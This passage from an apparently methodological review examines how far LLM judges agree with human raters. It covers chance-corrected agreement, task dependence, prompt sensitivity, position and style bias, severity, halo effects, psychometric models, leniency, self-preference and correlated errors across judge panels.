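Norman and colleagues' main result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. A typical strong judge agrees with people 85% of the time but has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one-third because people chose A, B and "tie" about equally often.

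The arithmetic doesn't work. With chance agreement of one-third, kappa would be

(0.85 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.78

With two labels and chance agreement of 0.50, raw agreement of 0.85 would give a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70. A corrected figure of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 0.71 and therefore very lopsided labels, but the paper describes its labels as balanced. So the 0.85 and the 0.48 probably describe different sets of items.

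The paper's raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie. The paper doesn't say whether kappa does too, but kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one-third, a kappa of 0.48 means raw agreement of about 65% with ties, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on MT-Bench when they included ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of chatbots for emotional support, also found that including ties lowered agreement when it compared three judges with one another. They agreed on 82% to 91% of verdicts without ties, but on only 66% to 76% with them.

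RewardBench has no ties, so it provides another check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there is 0.956, which implies a kappa of 0.91, and the paper reports 0.90. On JudgeBench the implied and reported values differ by up to 9 points, so the counting may also be inconsistent in some other way.

If this inference is right, about 20 of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48 come from putting the ties back in, and the other 17 from correcting for chance. This matters when choosing a judge, since some judges may score low on MT-Bench because they rarely call ties, even though they can tell good answers from bad ones. For example, a judge that matches 85% of people's clear preferences but never calls a tie has a kappa of only 0.35 if a third of the human votes are ties.

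When Zheng and colleagues included ties, two people agreed on 63% of MT-Bench pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 judges' kappas with human raters range from 0.38 to 0.51. By this rough comparison, the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which may be why newer models hardly improved.

### Physics answers, essays and plots

Norman and colleagues' benchmarks differ in many ways at once. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, kept the subject and the models the same and varied the kind of work. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to physics questions, short essays and scientific plots. (Only three of them could read images, so only those three marked the plots.)

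| Work | Who set the human mark | Spearman correlation, by model |
|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | The person who wrote the question | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers | Majority of three markers | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same, with the correct solution in the prompt | As above | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The same, with a false solution in the prompt | As above | 0.59 to 0.74 |
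| 55 scripts of five essays each | Average of five markers | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| 1,400 plots | Three markers | 0.84 to 0.91 |

The models agreed poorly with the human markers on the essays, but the markers agreed no better with each other, with an average correlation of only 0.054 between any two. At that level, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of five markers a reliability of 0.22, which puts a ceiling of 0.47 on a model's agreement with that average. Even that ceiling may be too high, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between markers includes zero. If the true correlation is zero, the markers share no ranking of the essays for a model to match. The study's marks therefore can't show whether the models are good or bad at judging essays.

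The essay results also show that a low average error can be misleading. Without a marking guide or marked example essays, the models' combined marks were off by an average of 13.4 points out of 100. With both, the error fell to 3.2 points, less than half the typical difference between two human markers (6.8 points). Yet the correlation with the human marks stayed close to zero, so the models matched the usual level of human marks without identifying which essays people marked higher. By a rough calculation, giving every essay the average mark of 66 would have produced an error of only about 2.3 points.

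For the plots, by contrast, some of the high correlation may come from easy cases. The collection mixes students' plots with plots by older AI models, and the human markers gave the students' submissions an average of 64 out of 70, compared with 41 for the AI submissions. A judge could reach a respectable correlation just by telling the two groups apart. The judging models also saw the students' preceding notes and code, while the human markers saw only the compiled documents.

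When the prompt for the physics questions contained no solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had marked as worthless. These typically had plausible numbers and the right units but contained an error, such as a missing conversion. Adding the correct solution reduced that number to 2, but the number of good answers that all five models rejected rose from 9 to 12. The models had already rejected 9.361 yards, for example, because the textbook rounded it to 9.4.

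GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the physics questions, so agreement on real students' work might be different.

### Jokes, job applications and research ideas

A judge of humour is hard to assess because people often disagree about whether a joke is funny. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people completed three tasks with a chatbot: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. GPT-5 scored the results. To check its scores, three people rated 54 submissions for each task using the same rubric.

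GPT-5's average correlation with people was 0.301, and the average correlation between two people was 0.298. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with the raters about as closely as they agreed with one another. But the first figure compares GPT-5 with the average of three people, which is less noisy than a single person's rating. A fair comparison would use the correlation between one person and the average of three others, which should be about √(R₁ × R₃), where R₁ is the reliability of one rater and R₃ is the reliability of the average of three.

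| Task | GPT-5 with three people's average | Two people | One person with three others' average (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 0.575 | 0.387 | 0.50 |
| Message to an employer | 0.171 | 0.280 | 0.39 |
| Funny phrases | 0.156 | 0.226 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 now looks slightly better than a person at comparing pictures and clearly worse at the other two tasks. But with only 54 submissions, the confidence interval for 0.171 runs from about −0.10 to 0.42, which includes the value expected of a person.

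*InsightPro* (2026) tested judges on 72 research ideas in 12 scientific fields. Three experts scored the ideas for qualities such as novelty and soundness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts at 0.59, and the experts correlated with one another at 0.57. If the 0.59 refers to the experts' average score, a similar fourth expert would be expected to reach about 0.67. GPT-6 Astra had also generated the ideas it judged. Still, 0.59 is a strong result for such an open-ended task. Weaker models had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for a much smaller Qwen model. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on for both people and models.

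*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found much lower agreement on a similar task. Experienced researchers judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They discussed their disagreements before giving a final score, and the benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the result 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the confidence interval around 60% runs from 50% to 70%.

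The two studies may differ because InsightPro's ideas varied more in quality. They came from six systems, some probably much better than others, while two proposals by competent researchers may be hard to rank. The labels in TASTE may also reflect a consensus that formed during the discussion, which a model given only the proposals couldn't know about. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the conditions didn't allow for a considered opinion.

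### What AI agents did

AI agents can take actions, such as changing a customer's booking, and a judge must decide from a record of the conversation whether the agent did the right thing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 simulated requests to an airline and a shop. The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases when it judged them twice, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%.

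The second figure measures agreement with the benchmark's scoring program, not with people. The program checks whether the final database matches a correct version. The judge passed about 96% of cases, and the program passed 53%. Two evaluators with those pass rates would agree 53% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.07. The judge's high repeatability is also less impressive, because a judge that passed 96% of cases at random would give the same verdict on a second run about 92% of the time.

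Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the cases by hand. The following estimates are for how often each method would agree with these human labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's database check | 82% |
| Simple rule: did the agent change the database exactly when it should have? | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge | 74% |
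| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% |
| Calling every case correct | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy in the prompt | 58% |

In 11 of the 120 cases, the agent made a change the policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, apparently because it counted a polite ending with a satisfied customer, which many of these conversations had, as success. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of them. When Im added the policy to its prompt, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 cases that people considered correct in every respect.

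The simple rule beat every judge at catching these violations without failing good cases, but it had the advantage that someone had already specified for each task whether the agent should change anything. The human labels are also imperfect. The two annotators' kappa on whether the agent had followed the policy was only 0.31, even after they had met to agree on what the question meant.

Other studies of agents report far higher agreement. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and people agreed on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a mobile phone, kappa was 0.89. In *SecRespond* (2026), three models graded how agents responded to a computer break-in, and the models' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.94 with a security expert's.

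These judges had an easier task because their rubrics split the work into smaller parts. Im's judge had to decide whether a whole conversation was a success. *ShellBench* (2026) went further than the other rubrics and reduced each criterion to a short statement that is either true or false. Agreement with people was 89.9%, with a kappa of 0.75.

Even there, the judge's passes were more reliable than its fails. People confirmed 186 of the 198 passes they checked (94%) but only 64 of the 80 fails (80%). On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. A researcher who used this judge to count safety failures could get far too high a figure.

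### What predicts agreement

A checkable criterion seems to help agreement most. Agreement is high on whether an agent saved a file or whether a plot has labelled axes, and low on whether a joke is funny. Yeadon and colleagues made this their main conclusion in an earlier version of their paper, *Criterion-Referenceability Determines LLM-As-A-Judge Validity Across Physics Assessment Formats*, where they argued that agreement depends more on how far a task has explicit, observable features to grade, and on how reliable the human marks are, than on the model's ability. In the later version, which has a more cautious title, they say only that agreement depends strongly on the task.

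The caution makes sense because the essays and plots differed in more than their criteria. The essays were also similar in quality, and the markers disagreed about them. Most of the studies with rubrics also come from researchers who were validating a judge for their own benchmark, and who therefore had a strong incentive to choose criteria that a model could check.

Using the same rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 and people scored the answers from 0 to 2 with the same rubric, and GPT-5.4 also got three worked examples. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.40 on whether an answer followed from the documents the chatbot had retrieved and 0.14 on whether it was correct. GPT-5.4 had those documents, but they may not be enough to judge correctness if the chatbot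 retrieved the wrong ones.

A rubric can even cause disagreement if it defines a criterion differently from how the human raters understood it. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two recent models with SummEval's experts. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 for one model and −0.11 for the other. The fluency rubric required text without formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. If a judge took a point off each summary for this, alpha could fall below zero even if the judge ranked the summaries much as the experts did. Narayanan's judge, which used a different prompt, had a correlation of 0.43 with the same experts on fluency.

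The evidence on reference answers is better, because Yeadon and colleagues changed only the prompt. Adding a correct solution cut the models' average error from 13% of the available marks to 8%, while adding a false one raised it to 32%. In five cases, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks, because it didn't match the false solution. A reference answer therefore makes a judge more accurate only if it is correct, and researchers' reference answers are sometimes wrong. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) reports two faulty reference answers, found by checking disagreements between its judge and people on 93 answers.

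The judge model's skill matters most when it has to work out the right answer itself, as on JudgeBench. Results conflict on matters of taste. Stronger judges agreed more closely with the experts on *InsightPro*'s research ideas, but newer OpenAI models did almost no better than older ones on MT-Bench. With agents, Im found that replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the larger GPT-4.1 made no measurable difference, although GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better.

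The human panel may explain more of the agreement score than any property of the judge does, as it may have with the essays and TASTE. For some high scores, the panel's effect can't be estimated. *SecRespond* used only one expert, so nobody knows how far a second would have agreed with the first.

These findings suggest that a researcher testing a theory about clear writing could probably raise agreement between the judge and people by replacing "Is this explanation clear?" with "Does it explain every technical term?", but the second question covers only part of clarity. A fair test of the change would be to have the same people and the same judge rate the same texts using both questions, then check which ratings better predict whether readers understand the texts. None of the studies described here did that.

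## Checking a judge for unstable verdicts and systematic error

Low agreement with people doesn't show whether a judge is erratic or consistently wrong, and a judge that agrees with people often can still make errors in the same direction. Researchers therefore change one thing at a time and check whether the verdicts change.

| Check | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | Chance in the model's replies |
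| Reword the instructions without changing their meaning | Sensitivity to wording |
| Swap the order of two answers | Preference for a position |
| Change an answer's length or style but not its content | Preference for length or style |
| Use another version of the model | Differences between versions |

The first check is to repeat each judgement unchanged, because random variation affects all the later checks too. If 5% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 7% change after a rewording, the new wording probably accounts for only about 2 percentage points. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses the term "switch rate" for the share of items whose verdict changes when one design choice changes. The study compared 60 judge designs by having each mark 600 answers right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Even on this fairly easy task, the designs disagreed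 about 171 answers.

### Repeating the run and rewording the prompt

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran several of these checks on the same essays. Twelve models from four companies scored 977 Portuguese essays that students wrote to practise for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each of its essays three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, though only Sunkavalli's own records establish the date.

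To measure repeatability, Sunkavalli calculated a dependability coefficient, which has the same form as the reliability of a panel's average, with repeated runs in place of raters:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + run variance / k)

Here k is the number of runs in the average. With the study's overall figures of 13,716 for the essays and 1,877 for the runs, φ is 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Nine of the judges reached a φ of 0.80 with one run, and the other three reached it with two. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting of 0.7. Lowering it to 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation, depending on the judge, and changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

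High repeatability is easy to achieve, but it doesn't make a judge accurate. Norman and colleagues found that highly repeatable judges can have severe position bias. In Sunkavalli's study, two trained people had marked each English essay, so the typical difference between their marks could serve as a benchmark. The best judge's error was smaller than this difference in only one of four sets of essays.

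Rewording the prompt had mixed effects. Sunkavalli ranked eleven judges from strict to lenient, then repeated the ranking with a paraphrased rubric. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.89 in Portuguese, which means about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped order. In English it was 0.56, which means about 12 pairs swapped. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that the wording of the concept, the context, the phrasing of the prompt and the choice of model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend using several prompts, several models and repeated runs.

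A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on the other criteria in the prompt. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had judges check chatbot replies against a single rule and then against a larger set containing that rule. In one reply, a chatbot encouraged a user to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the whole set. Nearly all the contradictions went in this direction, and they became more common as the set grew. A researcher who adds criteria to a prompt may therefore make the judge more lenient on the criteria already there.

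### Order, length and style

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge every pair of answers in both orders. A judge that always prefers the same answer will then choose the first position exactly half the time, so

position bias = (share of verdicts for the first position) − 0.5

The position bias equals (f − s)/2, where f is the share of pairs for which the judge chooses the first position both times and s is the share for which it chooses the second both times. In Zheng and colleagues' early test, Claude-v1 chose the first position both times in 75% of pairs and had a position bias of about 0.37.

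The highest position bias among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges was 0.192. Because the formula divides f − s by two, f − s was 0.384 for this judge, so its choice depended on order in at least 38% of pairs. The company LayerLens took the score to mean that order determined nearly one in five verdicts, apparently overlooking the division. Position bias can also be zero when order affects many verdicts, because opposite preferences cancel out. If a judge always chooses the first position in 20% of pairs and the second in another 20%, its position bias is zero, but swapping the answers changes its choice in 40% of pairs. Researchers should also report the percentage of pairs in which swapping the answers changes the judge's choice.

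Position may now matter less than formatting. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found a position bias of at most 0.04. The style bias, mostly a preference for text with markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Preferences about length differed in direction:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
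|---|---|
| Llama and two Gemini models | +0.24 to +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |

When Soumik cut answers short so that they lacked needed content, all five models preferred the complete versions in 88% to 100% of cases. Some models' preference for padded answers therefore isn't simply an inability to tell padding from substance.

A preference for headings is an error when a judge is rating accuracy, because headings can't make an explanation more accurate. They can make it clearer, so when a judge is rating clarity, researchers need to find out whether the headings help readers before treating the preference as bias.

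### How strictly judges mark

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than a reference does. In Sunkavalli's study the reference was the human score for each Portuguese essay, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Here are four of the twelve judges:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
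| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the most severe judge were 219 points apart, yet all twelve correlations with people were between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing the judge with the highest correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which gave scores 147 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays would have passed with the human markers but failed with one of the Amazon models.

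The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers, so the zero point is uncertain, but the 219-point gap doesn't depend on it. The English essays suggest that trained people differ much less than the judges do. The two human raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while the judges' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the range of eleven judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the difference, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

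Subtracting a constant may not solve the problem. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is regression to the mean, since the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people marked too harshly. Sunkavalli therefore grouped the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale in two of the four sets, but they did not in the third and stretched it in the fourth.

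The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Researchers can't always avoid switching models. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's during the study, which is why only eleven models scored the English essays. The models ran on a hosting service, and some of the changes may have come from the service's software.

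Agreement with people changed clearly in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that a new version would change severity and leave agreement about the same. A drop in agreement can therefore be a sign that a new version has changed the scores, but it doesn't show whether they went up or down. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably would take about 100 essays.

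### Halo

When a judge scores several criteria at once, its overall impression of an answer may influence every score, which is called a halo effect. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that popular judges scored on one benchmark. These correlations suggest a halo effect, but some correlation is expected because answers that are good in one respect are often good in others.

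Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove what an essay's overall quality and a judge's severity would predict, and then correlated the remainders. For the Portuguese essays, the judges' average halo was 0.264, compared with 0.148 for the trained human raters of two English sets. This exceeded the pre-registered margin of 0.10 by 0.016. But the judges and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed:

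| English essays | Judges' median halo | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 in the earlier calculation, which didn't include the judges. The measure depends heavily on whose ratings go into the model, so it is still unclear whether judges show more halo than people. Asking for each criterion in a separate request is a simple way to reduce halo in judges. When Sunkavalli did this, the median halo of six cheap judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

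### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory puts these separate checks into one calculation. It divides the variation in scores among its sources:

total variance = items + raters + prompts + occasions + interactions + remainder

An interaction is a difference that appears only in certain combinations, such as a judge that dislikes one particular essay. To estimate the parts, researchers have several judges score the same items several times. Differences between a judge's repeated scores for one essay reflect chance, and differences between the judges' averages reflect severity. Disagreements that remain after accounting for both are interactions. These are Sunkavalli's results for the Portuguese essays:

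| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 14,552 | 60.1% |
| Judges' severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays or topics | 3,716 | 15.4% |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

These figures show that extra money would reduce error more if spent on additional judges than on repeated runs of one judge. One run of one randomly chosen judge has an error variance of 4,048 + 3,716 + 1,877 = 9,641, which is a standard deviation of 98 points. Averaging three runs of that judge divides only the last term by three and lowers the standard deviation to 92. Averaging one run each from three judges divides all three terms by three and lowers it to 57.

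Adding judges to a panel does not remove an error they all share. The twelve judges' scores were on average 88 points below the human ones, and the variances in the table don't include this gap because they measure only differences between judges. The calculation also omits the effect of the prompt's wording. All the scores in the table came from one rubric, so any effect of its wording can't be separated from the judges' severity. Estimating that effect would require varying the wording.

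### Why an internal-consistency coefficient can't describe the judge

Some coefficients from educational testing need neither repeated runs nor human labels, which makes them tempting. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, for tests whose questions have yes-or-no results:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²]

When a judge uses a checklist, K is the number of points on the list, pⱼ is the share of texts that get a yes on point j, and s² is the variance of the texts' total scores. The coefficient is high if texts that get a yes on one point tend to get a yes on the others.

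Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested what KR-20 reveals about a judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a ten-point checklist, so that the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore get almost the same value, so it would be a mistake to attribute the 0.52 to an unreliable judge.

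Haiku was wrong on 4.72% of the points, almost always because it was too generous. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, a leniency that KR-20 does not detect. For instance, it credited one answer about refrigerators with explaining the expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

The KR-20 formula adds up over texts and checklist points but has no term for the judge. With one judge and one prompt, there is no variation between judges to measure, so the judge's errors become part of the other terms and can raise or lower the coefficient. Zhu calculated that errors scattered at random would have lowered it to 0.470, but Haiku's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. In an extreme case, if a judge tossed a coin for each text and then answered yes to all ten points or no to all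 ten, its KR-20 would be 1, the highest possible value.

The choice of texts has a much larger effect. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each point, and 0.68 when the answers ranged from nearly empty to nearly complete. A judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on a varied collection, and one with a 10% error rate scored 0.451 on a less varied collection. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient for the correct labels, and reporting separately how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects a point.

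### Item-response and Rasch models

Item response theory is a family of models that testing experts use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used one of them to separate the quality of a text from the behaviour of a judge's prompt:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − βₖ)])

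Here θ is the quality of the text, βₖ is the quality at which a score of at least k becomes more likely than not, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes texts around that point. Choi and colleagues gave seven models four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. A text's θ was the same for all four versions, but each version had its own α and βₖ.

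They set two thresholds. The first was for prompt consistency. For each version of the prompt, they calculated how much θ varied among texts with the same score. This figure should hardly change between versions, so its standard deviation should be less than 0.1 times its mean. The second threshold was for marginal reliability:

ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

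They considered values above 0.7 acceptable. No model met both thresholds on every criterion. On news summaries, GPT-4o mini's prompt consistency was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for factual consistency, so a model can be stable on one criterion and unstable on another. High reliability didn't guarantee validity either. Judges of images had ρ values between 0.80 and 0.96, but their correlations with human ratings were close to zero.

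Choi and colleagues interpret a low ρ as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the texts differ. If the uncertainty is 0.2 and the variance in quality is 0.8, a ratio of this kind is 0.8. If the uncertainty stays the same but the variance in quality is only 0.2, the ratio is 0.5, which would fail the test.

Another result from Choi and colleagues supports the objection. GPT-4o's ρ for the naturalness of chatbot replies was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. The model and the replies were the same, so the lower value doesn't show that GPT-4o is unable to judge naturalness. A low ρ is still a warning that this combination of texts, scale and judge won't separate good texts from bad ones, whatever the cause.

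Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a Rasch model, which is simpler because every source adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side of the formula is the log of the odds that a rater chooses answer k rather than the one below it. On the right, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the rater's severity and τₖ the threshold for answer k. A rater with a higher α needs a more hateful comment before choosing a stronger answer. If one rater's α is 0.5 lower than another's, the odds of the stronger answer are e^0.5, or 1.65, times as high for every comment and question. The model was applied to social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide.

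All nine models in the main analysis had a lower α than the median person, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily. Reversing the order of the questions significantly raised α for four of them, and for the most affected model it cut the odds of a stronger answer by 46%. The models' severity also depended on whom a comment was about. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, it differed significantly from the model's general severity. Relative to that general level, all nine labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily, and most labelled comments about gay people as hateful less readily. These differences matter most when a study compares target groups.

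The analysis also revealed a problem that agreement statistics had not shown. On a working scale, a comment should have to be more hateful to get each stronger answer, so the thresholds τₖ should increase. They didn't for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, so some middle answers were not the most likely choice for any comment. Yet the models agreed well with one another on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. Researchers could fix the disordered thresholds by merging answers, as the collection's creators had done for human raters.

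### Accepting wrong answers

Several studies have found that judges accept wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones. In *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. Overall, they recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Such a judge can still have high raw accuracy when most of the feedback is valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

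The size and direction of the error depend on the judge and the task:

| Study | Wrong answers that the judge accepted | Right answers that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AICET, feedback on programs | More than 75% | Less than 4% |
| *Checking the Checkers*, a language model on mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Zhu, points in science answers | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| *Beyond Case Law*, legal answers | 3% | 15% |

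*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, mentions a specialized mathematics model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was stricter than people because it rejected answers that were true but not specific enough. Researchers therefore can't adjust for leniency without first checking that the judge is lenient.

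Some papers instead report what share of a judge's errors are false acceptances. In *SLMJury* (2026), the share was 60% to 65% for the three best small judges. This share is hard to interpret because it depends on what proportion of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones is not biased towards either verdict, but if 70% of the answers are wrong, 70% of its errors will be false acceptances.

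### Preference for a model's own answers

A model that usually chooses its own answers may be biased toward them, or its answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies often failed to separate these two explanations. A model compared only with much weaker ones could correctly choose its own answer every time and still appear biased.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing judges with one another. Eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, one from each model. Self-preference is then

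average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). If the other seven judges put an answer in fifth place on average, the model that wrote it would typically put it at about 3.8. This held even for models whose answers were among the worst, and knowledge of who wrote an answer didn't explain it.

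A model could favour its own answers because their style is familiar, or because it has the same gaps in knowledge when judging as when answering. A model that has the wrong dose for a drug will write that dose in its answer and then accept it when judging. The comparison with other judges can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, researchers should avoid using a model to judge its own output. Using a judge related to the model being evaluated may also be a problem, according to Google guidance described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

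### When judges agree with one another

Adding judges seems an obvious remedy for the errors of a single one. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right with a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If all three judges make the same errors, their verdicts are always unanimous, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. This panel is less accurate than one whose judges make independent errors, even though its judges agree more often.

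Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, published in August 2026, gives the example of ten judges, eight of which label a passage as relevant to a question. If the eight share a family of models, a prompt or a blind spot, their votes may amount to much less than eight pieces of evidence. A standard formula estimates how much less. If k errors have equal variance and every pair correlates at r, the average of the errors varies as much as the average of

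k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 9/5.8, or about 1.6 independent judges. No number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families. Their main task was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of 100 people determined the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. On two related tasks the results were similar:

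| Task | Independent judges that nine are worth | Majority correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The last column overstates the advantage of using a single judge, because nobody knows which judge is best until the right answers are available. A fairer comparison is with independent judges of the same quality, whose majority would have been right about 94% of the time on MNLI. Differences in item difficulty explained little of the shortfall from that figure. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

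Too much agreement among judges can be a sign that they are not independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that a large enough group of independent judges will nearly always include some who disagree, even if the majority is reliable. Nine independent judges with 80% accuracy would have a correct majority 98% of the time but be unanimous only 13% of the time. Kohli's judges were right about 68% of the time on average, so if they were independent, they would have been unanimous on roughly 3% of items. They were unanimous on 32%, and 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong.

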